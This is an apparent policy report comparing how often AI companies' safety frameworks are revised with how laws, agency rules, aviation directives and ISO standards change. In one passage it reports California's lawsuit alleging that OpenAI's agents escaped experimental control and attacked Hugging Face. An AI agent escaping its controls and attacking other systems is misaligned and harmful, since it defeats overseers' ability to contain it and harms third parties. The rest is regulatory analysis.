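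The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review need not lead to any changes. If the developer makes a "material" modification, a term the Act does not define, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act repeats these duties almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment that put the act in its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is that New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Those rules could require developers to send their frameworks to the office, under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

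The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. Providers that don't sign the Code must show that they meet the obligations another way. Those that sign accept the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and sets out how to keep it that way. A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, has become inadequate. A serious incident could be such a reason. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes "how and why" the text changed. The signatory must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update.

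| | California | EU Code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | At least once a year |
| After a change | New text and justification published within 30 days, if the change is material | Changelog for every update; full text to the AI Office within five business days | Same as California |
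| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What the laws make binding

SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to comply with its own framework, or making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty depends on the violation's severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. New York's rules are much the same.

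A California State Assembly committee analysis records that legislators cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption while considering the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's amendment reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million. For the smallest company that California's law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it is negligible, although several violations would add up and a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would be embarrassing.

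The EU has stronger powers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The fines in the table come from Article 101 of the AI Act. In each yearly assessment, signatories must also record any of their own failures to follow the framework, the reasons for them and a plan to prevent more.

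### Whether a company may weaken its framework

In California, a company appears to be free to change its framework, provided that it publishes the new text and gives a reason. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Nobody outside the company has to approve a change, and the Act does not define an adequate justification.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model before release. On 9 March it publishes a new version that makes these tests optional, and explains that the tests were delaying releases. On 10 March it releases a model that no outsider has tested. The company seems to have complied, because it followed its current framework and justified the change.

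The case is less clear if the company approves the change on 1 March, releases the model on 10 March and publishes the new text on 31 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but on the day of the release the public could see only the old text. SB 53 does not specify which version the company had to follow in the meantime. The 30-day allowance suggests that a change can take effect before the company publishes it. But a duty to publish a framework and comply with it would achieve little if the company could follow an unpublished version instead.

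Nothing in the Act lets a later revision excuse an earlier breach, and a justification that misrepresented the company's handling of catastrophic risk could itself be a violation. These limits do not stop a company from lowering its standards.

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law over the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law in similar terms, saying that a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it "as needed" but cannot violate it or lie about it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

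Other laws can prohibit conduct that a framework permits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Revising a framework would be no defence to such a claim, because the claim concerns what the company told people at the time.

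A signatory to the EU Code has less freedom. Its framework must include measurable risk tiers and remain at least state-of-the-art after an update. The signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. A company that replaced a demanding test with a vague promise could therefore break the Code even if it fully documented the change. How much these requirements constrain companies depends on how the AI Office interprets "state-of-the-art" for practices that are only a few years old.

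### Two sets of documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary framework and a separate one for complying with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first such plan from a major AI company. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026.

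One reason for the split is that the laws and the companies define catastrophe differently. SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents to keep the policy focused. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal figures.

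The laws have also brought persuasion back into OpenAI's safety documents. The company dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its compliance document covers "harmful manipulation", one of the risks that the EU Code singles out. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and describes no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires them for this risk. The public document is a summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the full version may include tiers. Anthropic added what it called "nascent" tiers for manipulation in March 2026.

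Anthropic has revised its compliance framework three times:

| Version | Date | Main change in Anthropic's changelog | Days since the related policy revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version | – |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Risk tiers revised in all four categories | 6 (after 3.0) |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Thresholds for automated research and novel weapons revised | 67 (after 3.1) and 13 (after 3.3) |
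| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again | 16 (after 3.4) |

Anthropic's changelog names versions 3.1 and 3.4 of the policy, while the links to 3.0 and 3.3 are inferred from the dates and subjects. If there has been no later version, Anthropic has revised the compliance framework at a rate of 3.1 times a year, higher than the Responsible Scaling Policy's long-run average of 2.5. Over the same seven months, though, it revised the policy five times. Anthropic seems to change the voluntary policy first and update the legal document afterwards, sometimes slowly. It clarified its automated research threshold in the policy in early April, but the legal document contained an older definition for the next two months.

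OpenAI promises to assess its compliance framework at least every 12 months and to publish a changelog, with justifications for material updates, within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the process and presents material updates "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. This process is more formal than the one for the Preparedness Framework, which the chief executive can change without going to the board first.

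Some of the most demanding promises are only in the voluntary documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, while its compliance framework mainly covers its released models, along with some risks from internal use. If SB 53 applies only to the document that a company designates, OpenAI could break its promise to halt without failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

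A company may not be able to choose in this way. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The ban on misleading statements also covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in. A company that ignored its voluntary framework while publicly claiming to follow it could therefore still violate that ban.

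### Why revision has not slowed

Ten of the 19 revisions to companies' voluntary frameworks came in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so there is no visible slowdown. It is too early to rule out an effect, since nobody knows how many revisions companies would have made without the law, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules only since August. The design of the laws suggests several reasons why revisions have not visibly slowed.

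The California and EU rules penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for changing it. This gives a company that expects to miss a commitment a new reason to revise, because it can remove the commitment first as long as it publishes an explanation. Penalising breaches may also encourage vague commitments, because it is much easier for a regulator to show that a company missed a numerical limit than that it judged a risk badly. xAI replaced its numerical thresholds with a general judgement six months after SB 53 took effect, but it has not explained why, so the change may have been unrelated to the law.

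The rules also call for revision directly. Under the EU Code, a company's tiers must include at least one that its model has not reached, so progress in AI eventually makes any list of tiers out of date. A model reaches OpenAI's top tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This tier closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI's Astra reached in September 2026. If Astra also belongs in the top legal tier, OpenAI needs to add a higher one.

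Companies made some revisions at least partly to comply with the laws, including xAI's in December 2025 and Microsoft's move to a looser schedule for discussing improvements. Google DeepMind also went from promising to update its framework every year to promising to review it, which is closer to what the laws require.

A company that keeps its voluntary framework separate from the one required by law can revise the voluntary one without necessarily triggering a legal duty. Anthropic and OpenAI still have to keep the two documents consistent enough to avoid misleading people, but neither law requires them to update both at the same time.

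### Risk tiers and lock-in

The EU Code was finished in July 2025, when the leading frameworks were built around levels of capability with safeguards for each. It requires much the same structure, in that a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the main risks and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. California and New York require thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" but don't have to.

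Seven months later, Anthropic moved its own policy from fixed safety levels to arguments for safety, because it did not think it could specify in advance which tests and safeguards would be needed. But the compliance framework it writes for regulators still has numbered risk tiers, a design Anthropic has partly abandoned in its own policy.

This looks like a mild case of lock-in. Anthropic's policy still contains capability thresholds, and most of what it gave up was the fixed package of safeguards attached to each level. The Code does not specify what the tiers must contain, and Anthropic has revised its own three times. Lock-in also implies that people know of something better, but a regulator might reasonably prefer fixed tiers because outsiders can check them more easily.

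The law also did not force Anthropic to split its documents. METR (2025) published a template for a single framework that marks which parts come from the EU Code and which from SB 53. A company could add its own commitments to a template like this. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it lets developers choose how to implement their safety measures, and writing a separate compliance document is one use of that flexibility. So far, the split has caused some duplication and a few weeks of inconsistency.

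The risk is greater if other countries copy the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. A company can easily maintain one extra document for one regulator, but would find it harder to abandon tiers if a dozen regulators asked for them. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. By comparison, Anthropic made all eight revisions to its own policy in less than two years.

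### A duty to list every change

Neither California nor the EU clearly requires a company to say exactly what it has changed. A justification explains why a company revised its framework, but a reader may still have to compare two long documents to find the changes. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

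Anthropic's compliance framework goes further than SB 53 requires by including a changelog. But the entry for version 1.1 records only that the company revised its tiers in all four categories to "better align" with its threat models and assessments, so a reader cannot tell whether any tier became easier or harder to reach. Anthropic has also withdrawn the earlier texts, and SB 53 does not require a company to keep old versions online.

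The duty to justify changes has not obviously made companies' accounts of those changes more complete. Zhu found a strict silent revision rate of 60% across three revisions from before SB 53 took effect and 67% across five from afterwards, though with so few revisions the difference means little. An auditor who reads only the current framework will treat every unannounced weakening as the normal standard.

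A complete list of changes would not be a great burden. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made 86 material changes, the most in any revision Zhu traced. At 40 words each, a list of them would run to about 3,400 words, a quarter of the length of the account Anthropic published. Regulators might not need new legislation to ask for such a list. The EU Code already requires a changelog to describe "how" a framework has changed, and the AI Office could issue guidance that this means describing each change. The AI Office already receives every update, so it could check the lists against the frameworks themselves. New York's new office can consider additional publication requirements under its rule-making power.

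The obvious weakness is that companies would classify their own changes. A developer could call a weakening a clarification, or publish a redline that marks every minor edit without flagging the important ones, a danger that Zhu acknowledges. A regulator might be able to catch this, since the AI models that rechecked Zhu's coding largely agreed on which changes were material and in which direction they went. But the models were all applying Zhu's definitions, and SB 53 contains no such definitions.

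A duty to list changes could also lead companies to make fewer specific commitments, since vague ones rarely need changing. It would not cover rules that a company puts in blog posts, as OpenAI did with its new controls on training in 2026, or changes in how staff interpret wording that stays the same. If SB 53 covers only the documents that companies write for compliance, Anthropic could rewrite the whole Responsible Scaling Policy again without having to list the changes.

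## Statutes and government regulations

By 5 December 2026, the EU and New York had each amended their AI laws once, while California had apparently not amended SB 53. Colorado had amended its AI Act twice. That act was one of the earliest broad AI laws, and it covers automated decisions about things like jobs and loans rather than safety frameworks.

| Statute | Signed | Amended | What changed | Amendments a year |
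|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | August 2025 | Start date only | 0.8 |
| | | 14 May 2026 | Duties and start date | |
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 27 July 2026 | Duties and dates | 0.4 |
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | – | – | 0 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 19 December 2025 | 27 March 2026 | Duties and penalties | 1.0 |

Measured from the dates they were signed, the four laws have a combined age of 7.2 years and have been amended about 0.6 times per law per year (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.4). Two of the amendments barely qualify, because Colorado's first only moved a date and New York's governor had agreed to the changes there before signing the original bill. Excluding these two lowers the rate to about 0.3. The rate is also about 0.3 if amendments count only once companies must comply with them, because the new duties in Colorado and New York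 start on 1 January 2027.

### What the amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, is the AI Act's first substantive amendment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus took effect. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws has until 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

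The omnibus also strengthened some duties and weakened others. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI now only have to "support the development" of that understanding, which would probably count as a weakening under Zhu's coding rules. The Commission also lost its power to approve codes of practice through a formal legal act, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect.

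White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025, so the amendment took 250 days, about as long as Google DeepMind leaves between versions of its framework.

Colorado's governor signed the original AI Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that they failed to agree in their regular 2025 session and, in a special session, only postponed the start to June 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that a senator introduced a replacement bill on 1 May 2026, both chambers passed it by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

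Thirteen days is shorter than the gap between any two of Anthropic's revisions, but the bill came after two years of argument and only weeks before the old law's deadline. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Colorado formally repealed and re-enacted its provisions, which counts as one revision here, as does a company replacing its framework under a new title.

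New York's amendment is more like the last stage of passing the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a local practice in which the governor signs a bill in return for a promise that legislators will pass a second bill making agreed changes. The governor had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise replaced much of the text with California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

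California's count of zero amendments excludes rules added through separate acts, just as OpenAI's count excludes additions it made to its own rules in blog posts. In 2026 the state enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a system for independent organisations to audit AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Colorado and New York made all three of their amendments before companies had to comply with the laws, and the EU's amendments mostly concerned rules that did not yet apply. Legislators therefore had little experience of how the laws worked in practice. They were responding largely to objections from industry and governors and, in the EU's case, to late preparations. Anthropic, by contrast, had applied its policy for a year before revising it. Most of the legal changes also gave companies more time or fewer duties, so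 a tendency to loosen early promises is not unique to voluntary frameworks.

### Updating a law without amending it

Some AI laws allow particular details to be updated without a new statute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it under the strictest rules for such models. *Article 51* of the Act requires the European Commission to change this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

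Fixed thresholds of this kind go out of date because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic assumes in an example, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, a ninth of the threshold. The Commission might also have reason to raise the threshold if so many models exceed it that it no longer distinguishes the most capable ones.

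To change the threshold, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a regulation it can make under powers from the main law. Before adopting it, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. The process could take well under a year, but the Commission decides when to begin.

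EU policymakers were considering an update to the threshold in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI app drew wide attention, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The threshold in the Commission's published text is still 10^25.

California's legislature kept more control, since changing SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" would take a new statute. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first recommendations as due by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis from July 2025.

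Both mechanisms mainly adjust which models or companies a law covers. They do not let officials rewrite the central duties, such as California's requirement that developers review their frameworks once a year. New York gave its financial regulator broader power to make rules, but nobody yet knows how often the regulator will use it.

REACH, the EU's 2006 law on chemicals, empowers the European Commission to keep part of the law up to date by amending an annex that lists restrictions on dangerous substances. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026) changed that annex in April 2026 to deal with a single substance, 2,4-dinitrotoluene, in manufactured articles. The annex is as binding as the rest of the law, so counting only the legislature's own amendments would make REACH look much more static than it is.

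AI laws may be harder to update when jurisdictions copy them from one another. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, and leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to produce evidence that can inform later laws. But it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. If its definitions turn out to be poor, each state that borrowed them will have to amend its own law.

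### How often legislatures rewrite older laws

New and disputed laws are a poor guide to how often legislatures amend statutes over decades. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examines why Congress amends some major laws and leaves others alone. It traces the difference partly to political conditions when a law passed, such as whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. A single average for all statutes would therefore hide a lot of variation.

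Three US laws on pollution and chemicals give a rough idea of the slow end of the range:

| Statute | Enacted | Major rewrites | Rewrites a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act (modern form) | 1970 | 1977, 1990 | 0.04 |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | 1974 | 1986, 1996 | 0.04 |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | 1976 | 2016 | 0.02 |

Together, these have been rewritten five times in a combined 158 years, or about once every 32 years. They are well-known examples rather than a representative sample, and the count excludes smaller amendments.

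The smaller amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act matter less because they did not change its main provision for restricting chemicals already on the market. Between 1976 and 2016 Congress added new parts on asbestos in schools, radon and lead paint, but the main provision still required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with an unreasonable risk. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail.

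The EPA did not complete another ban under that provision before Congress rewrote it in 2016. This is a clear case of lock-in, because the defect was widely known for 25 years and people had proposed alternatives. Counting every amendment to the act would not reveal the lock-in, since Congress kept amending other parts.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has also been stable so far. The EU adopted it in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since May 2018. A required review of a law, like one of a company's framework, may not lead to a revision. The Commission must report every four years on how the GDPR is working, and it proposed no amendments when it did so in 2020 and 2024. It proposed changes in 2025, but the EU had still not amended the regulation by the end of that year.

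Companies' obligations under the GDPR changed during those years anyway. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that thousands of companies had relied on to send personal data to the United States. They had to find another legal basis for these transfers, though the text of the GDPR had not changed. A court's interpretation can therefore change what a statute requires, much as a company's interpretation can change what its own framework requires, but the company does not control the court's interpretation.

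Legislatures can avoid long gaps between revisions by giving a law an expiry date. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees to help pay for reviewing new medicines, but its authority to charge them lasts five years at a time. Congress renewed it in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022, and often changed other drug rules in the same act. These renewals amount to 0.18 revisions a year, several times the rate for the laws in the table. The deadline forces a decision because the agency would lose much of its funding if the authority expired. California's yearly review of definitions has no such consequence if legislators ignore it.

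### Notice-and-comment rulemaking

A statute usually leaves the details to a government agency, which fills them in with regulations. In the United States, agencies make most important regulations through a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking:

1. The agency studies the problem and drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, normally for up to 90 days.
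2. The agency publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and explains its legal authority.
3. Anyone can send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency considers the comments, responds to the important ones and revises the text. The White House office may then review it again for up to 90 days.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a rule with large economic effects.
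6. People whom the rule harms can challenge it in court. A judge can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers, ignored an important part of the problem or failed to explain its decision.

An agency generally has to follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule as to issue one. If both reviews take the full 90 days and the comment and waiting periods last 60 days each, these steps alone take 300 days.

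Research and drafting add much more time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 significant rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to almost 14. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), it found that 58 standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average.

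The procedure lets outsiders see the new text while they can still influence it, and lets them go to court if the agency's reasons are poor. They can do neither when a company revises its safety framework. Both rights also slow the agency down, because it tries to anticipate every objection that a judge might later accept.

### How often agencies revise their rules

Even with a procedure this slow, agencies can revise their rules often. Congress and successive presidents have ordered agencies to review old rules partly because they assumed that agencies leave finished rules alone. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by tracing rules at three federal agencies after publication, and found 462 revisions to 183 original rules, or about 2.5 revisions per rule.

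Agencies made many of these revisions without a formal order to review their rules. Wagner and colleagues found that agencies had several incentives to update rules, including pressure from regulated groups. A company that finds a requirement unworkable will keep telling the agency, which may prefer fixing the rule to spending years enforcing a bad one.

This is good evidence that regulations change after they are adopted, but converting the average of 2.5 revisions per rule into an annual rate requires the ages of the rules. If the rules were ten years old on average, the rate would be 0.25 revisions a year, and if they were 20 years old, about 0.13. The average also does not show how many rules the agencies never revised, or how much each revision changed. The three agencies may also be unusually active.

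Pressure from affected groups can also keep a rule in place, as it did with OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals. This case closely resembles the fear about AI frameworks. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without notice and comment. In 1971 OSHA used this power to adopt limits for about 400 substances from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists.

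The association has kept updating its list every year, but most of OSHA's limits still date from 1971. OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 with one rule that tightened or introduced limits for 376 substances. Industry groups and unions both sued, and in 1992 an appeals court threw out the whole rule, mainly because OSHA had not shown separately for each substance that the new limit was necessary and feasible. OSHA now acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated.

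So a government copied an early voluntary standard into law through a quick procedure but could change it only through a slow one, while the standard's private authors kept improving it. Legislators could create the same problem by writing numerical thresholds from early safety frameworks into law. California and New York have mostly avoided this by requiring developers to set their own thresholds.

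### Airworthiness directives

Some binding rules change quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues several hundred airworthiness directives a year, each requiring operators to deal with an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or equipment. The FAA must first find that the condition exists in one product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A directive specifies the affected models, the inspection or repair they need, and a deadline, often in flight hours or landings.

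The FAA's procedure depends on the urgency. If there is time, it publishes a proposal and takes comments, usually for 45 days. If waiting would be dangerous, it can skip the comment period under the "good cause" exception in US administrative law, issue the final rule at once and invite comments afterwards. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to the owners and operators of the aircraft, who must comply as soon as they receive it. The directive binds everyone else after it appears in the *Federal Register*.

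On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA issued a binding emergency directive that grounded about 171 similar aircraft until operators had inspected them. No AI developer has revised its safety framework that quickly after an incident.

A short set of standing rules makes the directives enforceable. Anyone who operates an aircraft that does not meet an applicable directive breaks the law, and each flight is a separate violation. The FAA can fine the operator or suspend its licence to fly. An operator may fix the problem another way only if the FAA approves. The FAA knows whom to contact because owners must register their aircraft, and it often learns of defects early because manufacturers and airlines must report them.

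Most directives add a requirement for a different product rather than changing an earlier requirement. Formally, however, they all amend the same section of the aviation regulations. The formula k / T therefore gives that section several hundred revisions a year, far more than any safety framework, which would be misleading as a comparison. The standing rules that make directives binding have changed little since the FAA rewrote them in 2002. The FAA can act quickly in individual cases partly because it doesn't have to renegotiate those rules each time.

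A rule made quickly can still be inadequate. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. It gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots what to do if a faulty sensor caused the aircraft to push its own nose down. The directive relied heavily on Boeing's analysis and did not require changes to the software responsible. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. In August 2020 the FAA proposed a replacement directive that required new software, took comments for 45 days, and issued the final version that November.

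## Technical standards

Regulators often leave technical details, such as how to test a gas cylinder or design a boiler, to formal standards written by committees of experts from companies, governments and universities. Like safety frameworks, these standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an employer requires them, but no company can change a standard by itself.

### How a standards body makes a revision

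The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 172 members, which are mostly national standards bodies. It usually revises a standard in five steps:

1. The responsible committee decides that the standard needs to change, often after a scheduled review, and gives the work to a group of experts.
2. The group writes a committee draft, and the committee discusses it until it reaches consensus.
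3. ISO circulates a "draft International Standard" to its members, who usually invite public comments in their own countries and then vote.
4. The members vote again on a final draft. The committee can skip this vote if the first one led to no technical changes.
5. ISO publishes the new edition and withdraws the old one.

ISO (2026) requires at least 75% of the members who vote to approve a change in each of two ballots, so slightly more than a quarter of them can block it. A working group has up to 36 months to produce a revised edition, according to *A Proposal for a Revision of ISO Modula-2* (2020), a paper in favor of updating the standard for an old programming language.

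A committee can also wait years before it starts a revision. ISO last issued a new edition of ISO 31000, its general guidelines on risk management, in 2018, and the next edition had only reached the committee-draft stage in December 2025. Every safety framework in this comparison was first published after the 2018 edition.

### Scheduled reviews and scheduled editions

Some standards bodies schedule a new edition, while others schedule only a decision about whether the old one will do.

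| Body or standard | Interval | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code (US) | 2 years | New edition |
| National Electrical Code (US) | 3 years | New edition |
| ISO standards | At most 5 years | Review, ending in confirmation, revision or withdrawal |
| IEEE standards (electrical engineering and computing) | 10 years | Revision, or the standard becomes inactive |

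The boiler code is revised every two years and the electrical code every three, whatever happens in their fields, so their revision rates are 0.5 and 0.33 a year. An ISO standard that is reviewed on time but confirmed unchanged at every review has a revision rate of zero.

OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)* contains ISO's own account of these reviews. If a committee has not reviewed a standard after five years, ISO automatically ballots its members on whether their countries use the standard, whether they have adopted it nationally or in regulations, and whether it is technically sound. ISO proposes withdrawing a standard that fewer than five countries use. So few members responded that in May 2016 ISO made voting compulsory for a committee's participating members. ISO also acknowledges that national bodies may give the wrong answers if they don't consult the right people.

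The European bodies have similar rules. CEN, which covers most subjects, starts a review five years after publication, according to its *Review of European Standards*. If a European standard copies an ISO one, CEN follows ISO's decision. CENELEC, the equivalent body for electrical standards, notifies the responsible committee within four years, and the committee decides by simple majority.

A standard may be confirmed because it is still good or because nobody is available to improve it. According to the Modula-2 proposal, the ISO subcommittee for programming languages tends to reconfirm standards that no longer have a working group. The main obstacle to revising the Modula-2 standard was finding people to do it, not the technical work. The same uncertainty applies to the safety frameworks that Amazon and NVIDIA have left unchanged.

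### How often reviews lead to a new edition

ISO published 1,533 documents in 2024 and had 25,703 in its catalogue, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*. The catalogue had grown by 592 since the end of 2023, when ISO (2024) counted 25,111 documents, so about 940 old ones must have left it. Since a new edition normally replaces an old one, at most about 940 of the 1,533 documents can have been revisions. The maximum rate was therefore 0.04 revisions per document a year, or one every 27 years.

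If each standard is reviewed at least every five years, about 5,000 should come up for review annually. Fewer than one in five of these reviews can therefore have led to a new edition. Most of the others seem to end in confirmation. In its list for December 2025, ISO recorded 338 standards as confirmed and 29 as withdrawn. At that rate, ISO would confirm about 4,000 standards a year, or four-fifths of those due for review. This is only a rough check, because ISO launches its reviews in four batches a year, so one month may be unrepresentative.

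ISO marked 234 of the 338 as "reconfirmed", so they had presumably passed an earlier review unchanged. The oldest, from the committee on lifting chains and slings, dates from 1972. A specification for a simple object may need no changes even after 50 years. In the same month, ISO circulated drafts to replace a 1982 steel classification and three 2023 parts of a standard on natural gas vehicles, so the interval between versions varies widely.

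The European figures are similar. CEN published 1,022 standards in 2025 and had 17,061 in force, which gives at most 0.06 revisions per standard per year. CENELEC published 418, including amendments, and had 7,873 in force, which gives at most 0.05. These figures are not fully independent of ISO's, because some CEN standards are copies of ISO standards.

Even ISO 9001, a very widely used quality management standard, changes about once a decade. ISO published it in 1987 and had revised it four times when another review began in 2020, according to CQI's *ISO confirms no change to ISO 9001*. That review kept the 2015 edition in place. IAQG, an aerospace industry group, reports that this was the first review of ISO 9001 to leave the standard unchanged. The majority for keeping it was slim, and there was extensive discussion of whether the standard needed to be clearer. ISO later began a revision,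 and BSI, the British standards body, has advised companies to use the final draft to prepare for it.

The best evidence suggests that standards for fast-moving technology do not change more often than other standards. *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, follows information and communication technology standards issued between 1988 and 2008. Its main sample has 3,551 standards and 4,671 versions, observed for a combined 36,179 years. Leaving out each standard's first version, there were 1,120 new versions, or 0.03 per standard per year. Counting the old versions that a successor replaced gives 0.04 instead. Both figures leave out amendments, so they understate how much the standards changed.

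Slow revision gives manufacturers time to recover the cost of factories they built around a standard, and it helps keep their customers' devices working together. AI companies don't build factories around safety frameworks, but their staff and outside evaluators do have to learn each new version.

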